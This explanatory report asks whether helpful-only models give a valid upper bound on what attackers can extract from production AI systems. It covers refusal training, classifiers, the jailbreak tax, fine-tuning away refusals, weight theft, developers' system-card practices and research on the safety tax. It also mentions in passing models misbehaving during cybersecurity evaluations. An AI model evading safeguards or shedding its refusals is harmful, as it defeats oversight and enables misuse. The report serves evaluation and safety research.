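# Are helpful-only models valid stand-ins for what outside attackers can extract?

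## What is a helpful-only model, and what does it stand in for?

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Developers build these versions mainly for internal testing. The public uses the production model, which has had safety training and runs behind further safeguards against misuse. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, developers often test the helpful-only version and treat its score as the upper limit of what an outside attacker could get from the released product. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the two versions differ and who the attacker is.

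### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. This training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. After pretraining, the network has absorbed a great deal about chemistry, programming and law, but it can only continue a text. Post-training makes it an assistant. Developers train it to imitate sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then have people or other AI systems rate its answers and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely (reinforcement learning).

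Models learn to refuse during post-training. Some of the sample requests are harmful, and responses that decline them earn high ratings. Because developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, a fully helpful model that has not yet learned to refuse may never exist at any point in the process, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A developer that wants one has to make it specially, for instance by leaving the refusal examples out of a separate training run or by training a finished model to comply. By their definition, a helpful-only model should refuse nothing and should be at least about as capable as the production model on uncontroversial subjects, where refusals play no part. The developer is responsible for meeting this standard, which the training does not guarantee.

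### Safeguards in the weights and outside them

Refusals come from two sources, which look much the same to the user. The model may decline because refusal training has shaped its weights, or a classifier, a separate AI system that screens prompts or answers, may flag the exchange as harmful and block it. Developers also monitor traffic for signs of misuse, ban accounts, and control who may use which product. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was preparing its Astra model for release, listing trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

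Where a safeguard operates determines whether an attacker can remove it. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals out. Classifiers, monitoring and bans run on the developer's own systems, so they don't affect someone who runs a copy of the model elsewhere. Someone who has to go through the developer's systems can't remove these safeguards and can only try to evade them.

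Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much the outer layer can affect the answers users get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the release, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Fable is for general use, while Mythos lacks some of the safeguards and was at first available only to a small number of trusted partners. The difference is a set of classifiers that are triggered by cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When one is triggered in the consumer apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In the API, which other software uses to send requests, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has set up a fallback. Fable 5 therefore scores much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers are not triggered and much like Opus 4.8 where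 they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model in two configurations, and organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

A developer can also adjust this outer layer after release. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. So what a biologist could get from Fable 5 changed two months after launch for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

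### Why testers want a model that does not refuse

These layers make it harder to measure a model's dangerous abilities. If the model refuses a question about pathogens, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered.

Bowen and colleagues faced this problem with four models from 2024 that they could access only in production form. To estimate the models' knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Counting only the unsafe requests each model answered would have made o1 look much less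 knowledgeable than GPT-4o.

Blocked answers also distort scores on current models, even on tests with no harmful purpose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when answers from Opus 4.8 replaced the blocked ones, and 56% when every block counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting blocks as failures lowered the score by less than a quarter of a point. The drop was concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers cover, which are also the subjects that matter most for misuse.

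Developers have the same trouble with their own models. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that refusals tended to lower results in three kinds of biological and chemical testing: red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model; uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have; and some of the automated tests. Anthropic took several of those scores from a helpful-only version instead.

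A helpful-only version can also provide evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the fully trained model refuses the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need.

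### Helpful-only is not the same as classifiers-off

A helpful-only or "railfree" model has its system-level guardrails disabled and shows no learned refusals, according to the July 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for developers before release. Switching off the classifiers alone does not produce a helpful-only model, because the refusal training is still in the weights.

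SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how far apart the two can be. OpenAI gave the testers the same underlying model under several safeguard settings. The refusal rates below are from one of the benchmarks, in which an AI agent is asked to evade the safety screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Classifiers | Refusals in the weights | Requests refused |
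|---|---|---|---|
| Production | On | Present | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Off | Present, but weak on this task | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Off | Present | 100% |
| Helpful-only ("railfree") | Off | Absent | 0% |

The 2.1% was unexpected because earlier pre-release versions had refused all of these requests with the classifiers off. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. Testing only the production setting would have missed the problem, since the classifiers blocked everything.

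The first version had a low refusal rate, but it still wasn't a helpful-only model. In some cases it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then helped with that instead. SecureBio warns that such help could still carry over to harmful inputs, but for measurement purposes the model had answered an easier question than the testers asked.

Developers' wording blurs the distinction. Anthropic's September card defines the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards," and in the next paragraph says that Mythos 5.1 also "has no safeguards." Yet Mythos 5.1 went through the full post-training, and Anthropic says it took some scores from the helpful-only version because of refusals. Mythos 5.1 is better described as a production model with some of its outer safeguards relaxed. Bowen and colleagues had found similarly loose wording a year earlier. Meta had reported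 cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused, and Anthropic's older term, "low-refusal," did not indicate how often those models refused. Anyone who reads a classifiers-off score as a helpful-only score will underestimate the model's ability wherever leftover refusals counted as wrong answers.

### The inference and its three assumptions

The argument for using a helpful-only test to limit claims about attackers is that an attacker has to use the production model, which is the same model with obstacles added. On this reasoning, the attacker cannot score higher on a dangerous task than the developer's best efforts can with the helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues more cautiously say that the test estimates the harm an adversary with unrestricted access could cause. They say it only approximates the worst case, because nobody can be sure of having drawn out everything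 a model can do.

**Same abilities.** The argument assumes that the helpful-only version is as able as the production model. Anthropic relied on this for Mythos 5. A footnote in the June system card says that the company did not directly compare the helpful-only version, an earlier snapshot, with the final model, but expected the abilities relevant to risk "to have been broadly similar." The assumption can fail in either direction:

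- The result is an underestimate if the final model gained ability after the snapshot, if the removal of refusals did damage, or if some reluctance survived. Anthropic saw the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.
- The result is an overestimate if safety training cost the production model some of its ability (the alignment tax), because the helpful-only version is then stronger than anything the public can reach.

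SecureBio's figures give the assumption some support. Four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology knowledge. However, those scores exclude refused questions, and answering questions is a narrower skill than completing a long project.

The argument also assumes that the attacker gets the model's full ability despite the safeguards. But a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, may produce a worse answer than a helpful-only model would give to a plain question. The share of performance lost is called the jailbreak tax. An attacker may also lose an account halfway through a project or get answers from the weaker fallback model. In each case, the helpful-only result overestimates what the attacker can extract.

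The argument assumes that attackers are no better than the developer at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. But a developer tests for a limited time before release, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available, with methods that may not have existed at launch. If attackers do better, the helpful-only result underestimates what they can extract. Bowen and colleagues accept this objection and advise readers to treat test results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin. That advice is hard to reconcile with using the same results as an upper bound on attackers.

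Some arithmetic shows when the two uses are compatible. Let H be the helpful-only score and A the score an attacker achieves. Let d be the production model's advantage in ability over the helpful-only version (negative if safety training weakened it), j the loss on the way in, and e whatever the attacker's elicitation adds beyond the developer's. Then

A = H + d − j + e

and the attacker stays at or below the helpful-only score exactly when d + e ≤ j. Real effects will not add up this neatly. Still, the formula makes it plain that a helpful-only result can be a true ceiling for a bad reason, with a large jailbreak tax covering for weak elicitation. If someone then finds a jailbreak that costs less, the ceiling fails, although neither the model nor the test has changed. The errors also differ in their consequences: an overestimate leads to restrictions that nobody needed, an underestimate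 to a release with safeguards that are too weak.

### What the attacker can reach

The size of each term depends on the attacker's access. Most people can only send prompts, through an app or the API, and they face every safeguard. They lose the most capability in getting past those safeguards, so a helpful-only score is most likely to overestimate what they can extract. For vetted customers, the developer has relaxed some classifiers. In the relaxed domains, the model's own refusals would be the main remaining safeguard against a malicious user who passed the vetting. SecureBio cites both trusted access and jailbreaks as reasons to keep the model's trained refusals strong even when the classifiers block everything.

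A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more control over the model. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without holding the weights. Developers typically screen the uploads, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which uploads got past the screening. They also noted in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data. An attacker with this access can weaken the refusal training itself, and may also be able to train the model to do better at the task. That lowers j and raises e. Any classifiers and monitoring on the service remain in place.

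Some attackers have the model's weights, either because the developer published them (an open-weight model) or because someone stole them. The developer's classifiers and bans don't apply to these attackers, who can fine-tune away the refusals to make their own helpful-only model. The developer's helpful-only model is therefore a closer stand-in for this case than for any other. These attackers lose little capability beyond what removing the refusals damages, and they have unlimited attempts to elicit what remains, so the main risk is that tests of the developer's model underestimate what they can extract.

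Developers take the theft of model weights seriously. Anthropic wrote that a determined, highly sophisticated and well-resourced state actor could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It added that it did not believe such actors were making this a priority. Bowen and colleagues warn that keeping a helpful-only version for research gives thieves another target, one with no refusals to remove. They think a model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be fit for release through an API with suitable restrictions, but that its developer should not give outsiders the weights.

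## Which versions do developers test, and what do they conclude?

Anthropic and OpenAI run their dangerous-capability tests on more than one version of a model. The version changes from one risk to the next, and sometimes between tests of the same risk, in both the system card that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later.

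| Risk | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for most expert testing and several automated scores | Trained model, with refusals counted as correct answers |
| Novel biological weapons | Final model for automated tests, helpful-only snapshot for most expert testing | Trained model and, on most tests, a helpful-only version |
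| Cyberattacks | Final model with outer safeguards off | Not named for the benchmarks |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only | Not among the risk categories assessed |

The choice of version matters most when a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the real model might reach the danger threshold even if a weakened version falls short of it. If a weakened version does reach the threshold, the real model presumably does too.

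### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but concludes that it has not crossed CB-2.

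The CB-1 decision would still hold if the helpful-only model were weaker than the final model. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. If some of those scores came from a weaker helpful-only snapshot, the final model would score even higher.

The difference between versions matters more for the CB-2 decision, which depends on weaknesses found largely in red teaming: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreadings of the scientific literature, and confident estimates that proved to be guesses. The participants generally used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in it than in the final model. Anthropic says the results remain relevant because similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the final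 model, but concedes that the difference does "modestly reduce our level of confidence."

The experts' ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, the biologists gave the model a median of 2 for uplift. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model as equal or worse, although Anthropic found modest gains across its tests. A flawed helpful-only snapshot could explain the mismatch, but the small number of raters could too. One of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes gave the model a 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

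Anthropic ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final model. These tasks look harmless, such as predicting the function of RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, so refusals are unlikely to affect the results. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. Anthropic considers success on such tasks necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. Still, the final model's results suggest high ability, while much of the evidence for ruling out CB-2 comes from the version Anthropic trusts less.

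OpenAI handles refusals differently. Its "High" threshold, like CB-1, concerns novices making known threats. To test for it, OpenAI ran the trained model and scored it twice, counting refusals first as wrong answers and then as right ones. OpenAI intends the second score as a conservative upper bound.

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Threshold from expert scores |
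|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The scoring rule changes the verdict only on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench. That test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The score is 63% if the tester counts refusals as wrong, 86% (38 out of 44) if the tester leaves them out, as SecureBio does, and 90% if the tester counts them as right.

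Counting refusals as successes protects against underestimating a model's ability, but it can also overstate it, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability. The method works when refusals are rare, but when they are common, developers need a version that answers the questions to measure the model's ability.

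For its higher "Critical" threshold, which covers experts developing novel threats, OpenAI does test a helpful-only version, because it has trained its models to refuse much of the relevant work. On four tests, it published scores for both the helpful-only version and the one trained to refuse, which is a rare direct comparison.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
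| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in an evolving bacterial virus (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding (OpenAI is retiring this test) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did worse on one test and slightly better on two, and both versions failed the last one completely. Differences this small may be noise, and neither version came near a threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology does not depend on which version it used.

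The comparison supports the assumption that the two versions have similar abilities, but only on tasks the trained model will attempt. OpenAI chose these tests as harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the trained model evidently attempted them. It would refuse an openly harmful task, leaving no second score to compare. The helpful-only model is a valid proxy only if the similarity carries over to harmful tasks, which these figures cannot establish.

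SecureBio also tested more than one version for the same card. It ran its knowledge tests on an ordinary pre-release checkpoint of Astra, leaving out questions the model refused, and used the helpful-only checkpoint for some of the longer tasks. When rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

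### Cybersecurity

To test for cyber risks, Anthropic used the final Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, not a helpful-only model. Its stated reasons are that this setting shows the underlying model's ability and matches what customers with Mythos access for cybersecurity can use. In one test, the model turned known flaws in an older version of Firefox into working exploits, outside the browser's usual protective sandbox, in 245 of 250 attempts.

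The model still had its refusal training when the outer safeguards were off. In a separate test, also without the outer safeguards, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent. Anthropic does not give a refusal rate for its cyber benchmarks. Refusals can have lowered the model's score very little on the Firefox test, where it succeeded 98% of the time. They could have lowered it more on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, where Mythos 5.1 achieved full exploits in 222 of 410 runs.

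Based on these results, Anthropic places the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need people to carry out large operations, and adds that the model is getting closer to the upper tier. As with CB-2, the best elicitation is needed to support the negative finding, here that the model has not reached the upper tier. A helpful-only run would have shown whether leftover refusals contributed to that finding.

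OpenAI judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI does not say which version it ran on the cyber benchmarks, but it was probably not the public configuration. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but with standard access it completed only 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

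The missing label does little to weaken the finding itself, since some version of Astra can evidently do the work. OpenAI warns, though, that the ExploitBench score may be inflated because the model remembered past vulnerabilities. The label matters more for judging how much of that ability the public safeguards remove.

Testing without safeguards also carries risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

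### Influence campaigns

Anthropic's test of influence operations is the clearest case of using a helpful-only model where the production model gives no score. The model has to run a deceptive campaign lasting several weeks across several simulated social media platforms, despite obstacles such as account bans. The campaign aims to depress voter turnout in one scenario and to inflame social divisions in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

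Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on the turnout scenario and 28.5 on the division scenario. Helpful-only Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26.0, and helpful-only Mythos 5 had scored 24.0 and 23.5. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

Anthropic drew different conclusions about Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although they scored only 2.5 points apart on the division scenario. In July it judged Opus 5 "well below" the necessary level, but in September it placed Mythos 5.1 within the range for Tier 2, its threshold for models that can run such campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic's account of the test does not give the score at which the Tier 2 range begins, so it is hard to judge how firm the "well below" finding was.

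Even so, Anthropic classified the Mythos 5.1 result as inconclusive. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer separates models near the threshold. In addition, Claude simulated the campaign's targets, but Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last. Both are problems with the test, so they would remain even if the helpful-only version matched the production model in everything except refusals.

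The trained models' refusals are better evidence of what an attacker can get by openly asking for a deceptive campaign than by hiding the purpose. In separate conversations, simulated users gradually revealed their intentions to the trained Mythos 5.1, which had no outer safeguards. Anthropic's reviewers found that it helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined the parts that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. An attacker who hides the purpose gets something between nothing and the helpful-only score, but Anthropic has not measured how much on the 32-point scale.

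### One model in two configurations

The Fable and Mythos releases make it unusually easy to see how the public product differs from the tested model, because only the safeguards differ. More people can now use at least part of Mythos, the less restricted model, than when Anthropic first offered it to partners in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic now uses Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, a vulnerability scanner for code that every Claude Enterprise customer can use.

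Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. The detector passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block it. Blocked requests usually go to the weaker Opus 4.8. These safeguards don't affect other subjects, and when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic could report leading results in finance and vision for the public version.

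Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests. It concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and offers no uplift beyond it, and it published no separate cyber capability scores for Fable. That conclusion is reasonable for a user who submits the tasks unchanged, but it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps the classifiers from firing, because that attacker would be using the stronger model.

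A single discount on the Mythos score therefore poorly describes what attackers can get from Fable. Either the weaker or the stronger model answers each request, and the overall result depends on how many of the important steps get past the classifiers.

Fable, Mythos and the helpful-only version stand in for attackers with increasing levels of access. Running the same test on all three would separate the effects of the classifiers and refusal training. Anthropic switches between the versions in its biological, cyber and influence testing, but does not run any one capability test on all three.

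OpenAI's access levels complicate the comparison in a similar way. Besides standard access and Daybreak Blue, OpenAI has trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. A suspected attacker may therefore face a more restrictive model than an ordinary customer does, in which case even a score from the standard public version would overstate what that attacker can extract.

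### The case for reporting results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of Bowen and colleagues' 2025 argument by the research organization FAR.AI, calls on developers to publish results from tests run both before and after safeguards are added. The earlier tests show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, whether through a jailbreak, malicious fine-tuning or theft of the weights. The later tests show whether the safeguards work, including under attack.

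Each result is ambiguous without the other. A model may look safe only because it is not very capable, and then the result does not show whether its safeguards would protect a stronger successor. If the published results cover only a well-protected model, readers cannot tell how much damage a breach would cause.

The four-model case study illustrates this with cut-offs of 60% accuracy on the chemistry questions and 20% compliance with the dangerous requests. The FAR.AI researchers chose both numbers arbitrarily for the demonstration.

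- OpenAI's o1 was above the accuracy cut-off and below the compliance cut-off. They judged it apparently safe to offer through a controlled API.
- GPT-4o was above both, which they called a serious safety concern.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55% accuracy) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) were below both, and might be safe even with broader access.

The demonstration shows that one measure is not enough to classify a model, since o1 would have been grouped with GPT-4o on knowledge alone but with Claude and Gemini on refusals alone. However, it falls short of the reporting it recommends. The knowledge scores came from production models, not versions from before safeguards were added. The compliance rates came from direct requests, so they do not show how well the safeguards would withstand attacks. Claude is in the safer group by only five percentage points, and the cutoff is arbitrary.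 *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

As Bowen and colleagues noted, the developer may have to build the pre-safeguard version specially. The 2026 cards support this. Anthropic's red teamers used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and OpenAI refers to "a new helpful-only model." The difference between the "before" and "after" scores then reflects both the safeguards and any other differences between the two versions, such as additional training or damage from removing the refusals.

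### What the published results leave out

FAR.AI researchers reviewed company practice in 2025 and found that OpenAI had reported both pre- and post-safeguard results for o1, but not yet for the o3 model behind Deep Research. Anthropic had published only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5, with few details of its methods. Meta had made a single vague statement about Llama 3.1, Alibaba had reported basic post-safeguard tests for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. The review did not include xAI, and its findings on Google concern a model now several generations old.

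Anthropic and OpenAI now publish both kinds of results, but usually on different tests. Anthropic reports the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 as benchmark scores. To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, it gives a helpful-only model up to 400 calls to the protected model and checks whether this automated attacker achieves a specific harmful goal. Because the tests differ, a reader cannot subtract one result from the other to find how much ability the safeguards remove.

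OpenAI comes closer to measuring the attacker's result and the unrestricted result on the same test. When outside testers find a jailbreak that gets prohibited help from Astra, OpenAI's procedure is to run the jailbroken model on part of ExploitBench and then on the full benchmark, to see how much ability it has lost. The four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, so the card contains no jailbroken-model score from them.

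Developers do not always make clear which version produced a score. In the summary of its risk evaluations, Anthropic writes that it ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it writes that several biological and chemical scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. When it discusses the automated results, it attributes every score to Mythos 5.1 without identifying which ones came from the earlier snapshot. Anthropic also calls that snapshot "representative" but does not publish scores for both versions on the same tests, so readers cannot check. OpenAI publishes such paired scores for biology but not for cybersecurity, and it does not explain how it made its helpful-only version.

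Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government AI security institutes access to pre-safeguard models under strict security. Anthropic says it lets external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. This access helps the public only to the extent that the published findings identify which version was tested.

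Unless a developer states which version of a model produced a score, nobody outside the company can tell whether the score is more likely to overestimate or underestimate what attackers could get from the public model. Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. OpenAI, for example, keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards private because parts of it could help attackers, but naming the version tested would help them very little.

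## Does safety training reduce what a model can do?

A jailbreak can only recover abilities the model still has, so if safety training destroyed some of them, a helpful-only model would overstate what attackers could extract. Experiments so far suggest that a model can learn to refuse without losing much ability, although crude training methods have badly damaged small models. Developers also have techniques that do remove knowledge. Whether the helpful-only version lacks that knowledge too depends mostly on whether the developer makes it before or after using them.

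### The alignment tax

Researchers call the ability a model loses through safety training the alignment tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2020. Early results were mixed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models of several sizes on people's ratings of the models' answers (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The smaller models got worse at standard language tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did about as well as before or better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by another group, which found that the same kind of training weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

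The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after training on human feedback. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI was more cautious about written answers, because the way it posed those questions favored a model that had learned to follow instructions.

The exam comparison covers everything GPT-4 learned from human feedback, so gains from learning to follow instructions could hide a loss from learning to refuse. Because a helpful-only model also learns to follow instructions, judging it as a stand-in would require comparing it with a finished assistant that has also learned to refuse.

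### The safety tax on reasoning models

Much larger losses appeared in 2025, in models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful request with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning. They then tested the model on competition math, graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

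| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B plus DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the reasoning score to below its level before reasoning training. If production models lost this much reasoning ability, helpful-only scores would greatly overestimate what attackers could extract. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterward.

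Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on the science questions by only one percentage point. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples reduce a model's abilities less when they resemble its own writing. However, the training also removed fewer of this model's harmful answers.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that guess on the smaller s1.1-7B. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average on four reasoning and knowledge tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they first had the model restate the same examples in its own words, the average after training was 48.7%, and the safety score was only three points lower than with the originals. Reasoning fell further as they added more original examples and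 recovered as they raised the share of restated ones. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. A behavior that can be taught with ten examples probably draws on something the model already knows, and there is no obvious reason why teaching it should require destroying other abilities.

The training method matters as well as the examples. According to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to imitate every word of a sample response, which disturbs general reasoning while giving only coarse guidance on the decision to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, limited the disturbance by restricting how the weights could change. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original table of weights W and adds a small correction:

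W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100, but a correction of rank 1 was enough to teach refusal. In models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, the rank-1 correction made answers about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Reasoning stayed close to its original level, with slightly lower scores on some tests and higher scores on others. The method lost its advantage on a model trained only to follow instructions, so it isn't better for every model.

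By November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, could train for safety with almost no average loss. They used reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculated one update for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If the two pulled against each other, they removed the conflicting part of the safety update:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

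The term ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the updates conflict. When it is zero or positive, the formula does not change the safety update. For small enough steps, the corrected update does not reduce reasoning performance.

| Model size (weights) | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Average of five tests | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | Average of five tests | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | Average of five tests | 73.4% | 73.8% |
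| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | General knowledge only | 86.6% | 85.3% |

The averages hide differences between tests. The 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two programming tests, stayed the same on another test, and rose slightly on three others. A similar loss in a production model would make a helpful-only cyber score an overestimate, even if general benchmarks showed no change.

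For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained the same models by standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward. The 7-billion-weight model lost between three and four points, and the 14-billion-weight model lost about one. Developers of production models also use reinforcement learning and train for several goals at once, so these smaller losses are probably a better guide to production models than the halving that Huang and colleagues saw. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

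### Unable or unwilling?

Some of the reported safety tax may reflect answers that couldn't be scored rather than lost ability. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, training on one set of safety examples reduced s1.1-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to 4.3%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so random guessing would score around 10%. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could count, whether because it refused, used the wrong format or ran past the limit of 5,000 tokens (fragments of text). Even before safety training, it scored only 28.7%, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size.

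DirectRefusal could also mislead because its examples all contain a short, fixed line of thought. A model trained on them may learn to think briefly about everything, which would lower its math score even though it could still solve the problems if it reasoned for longer.

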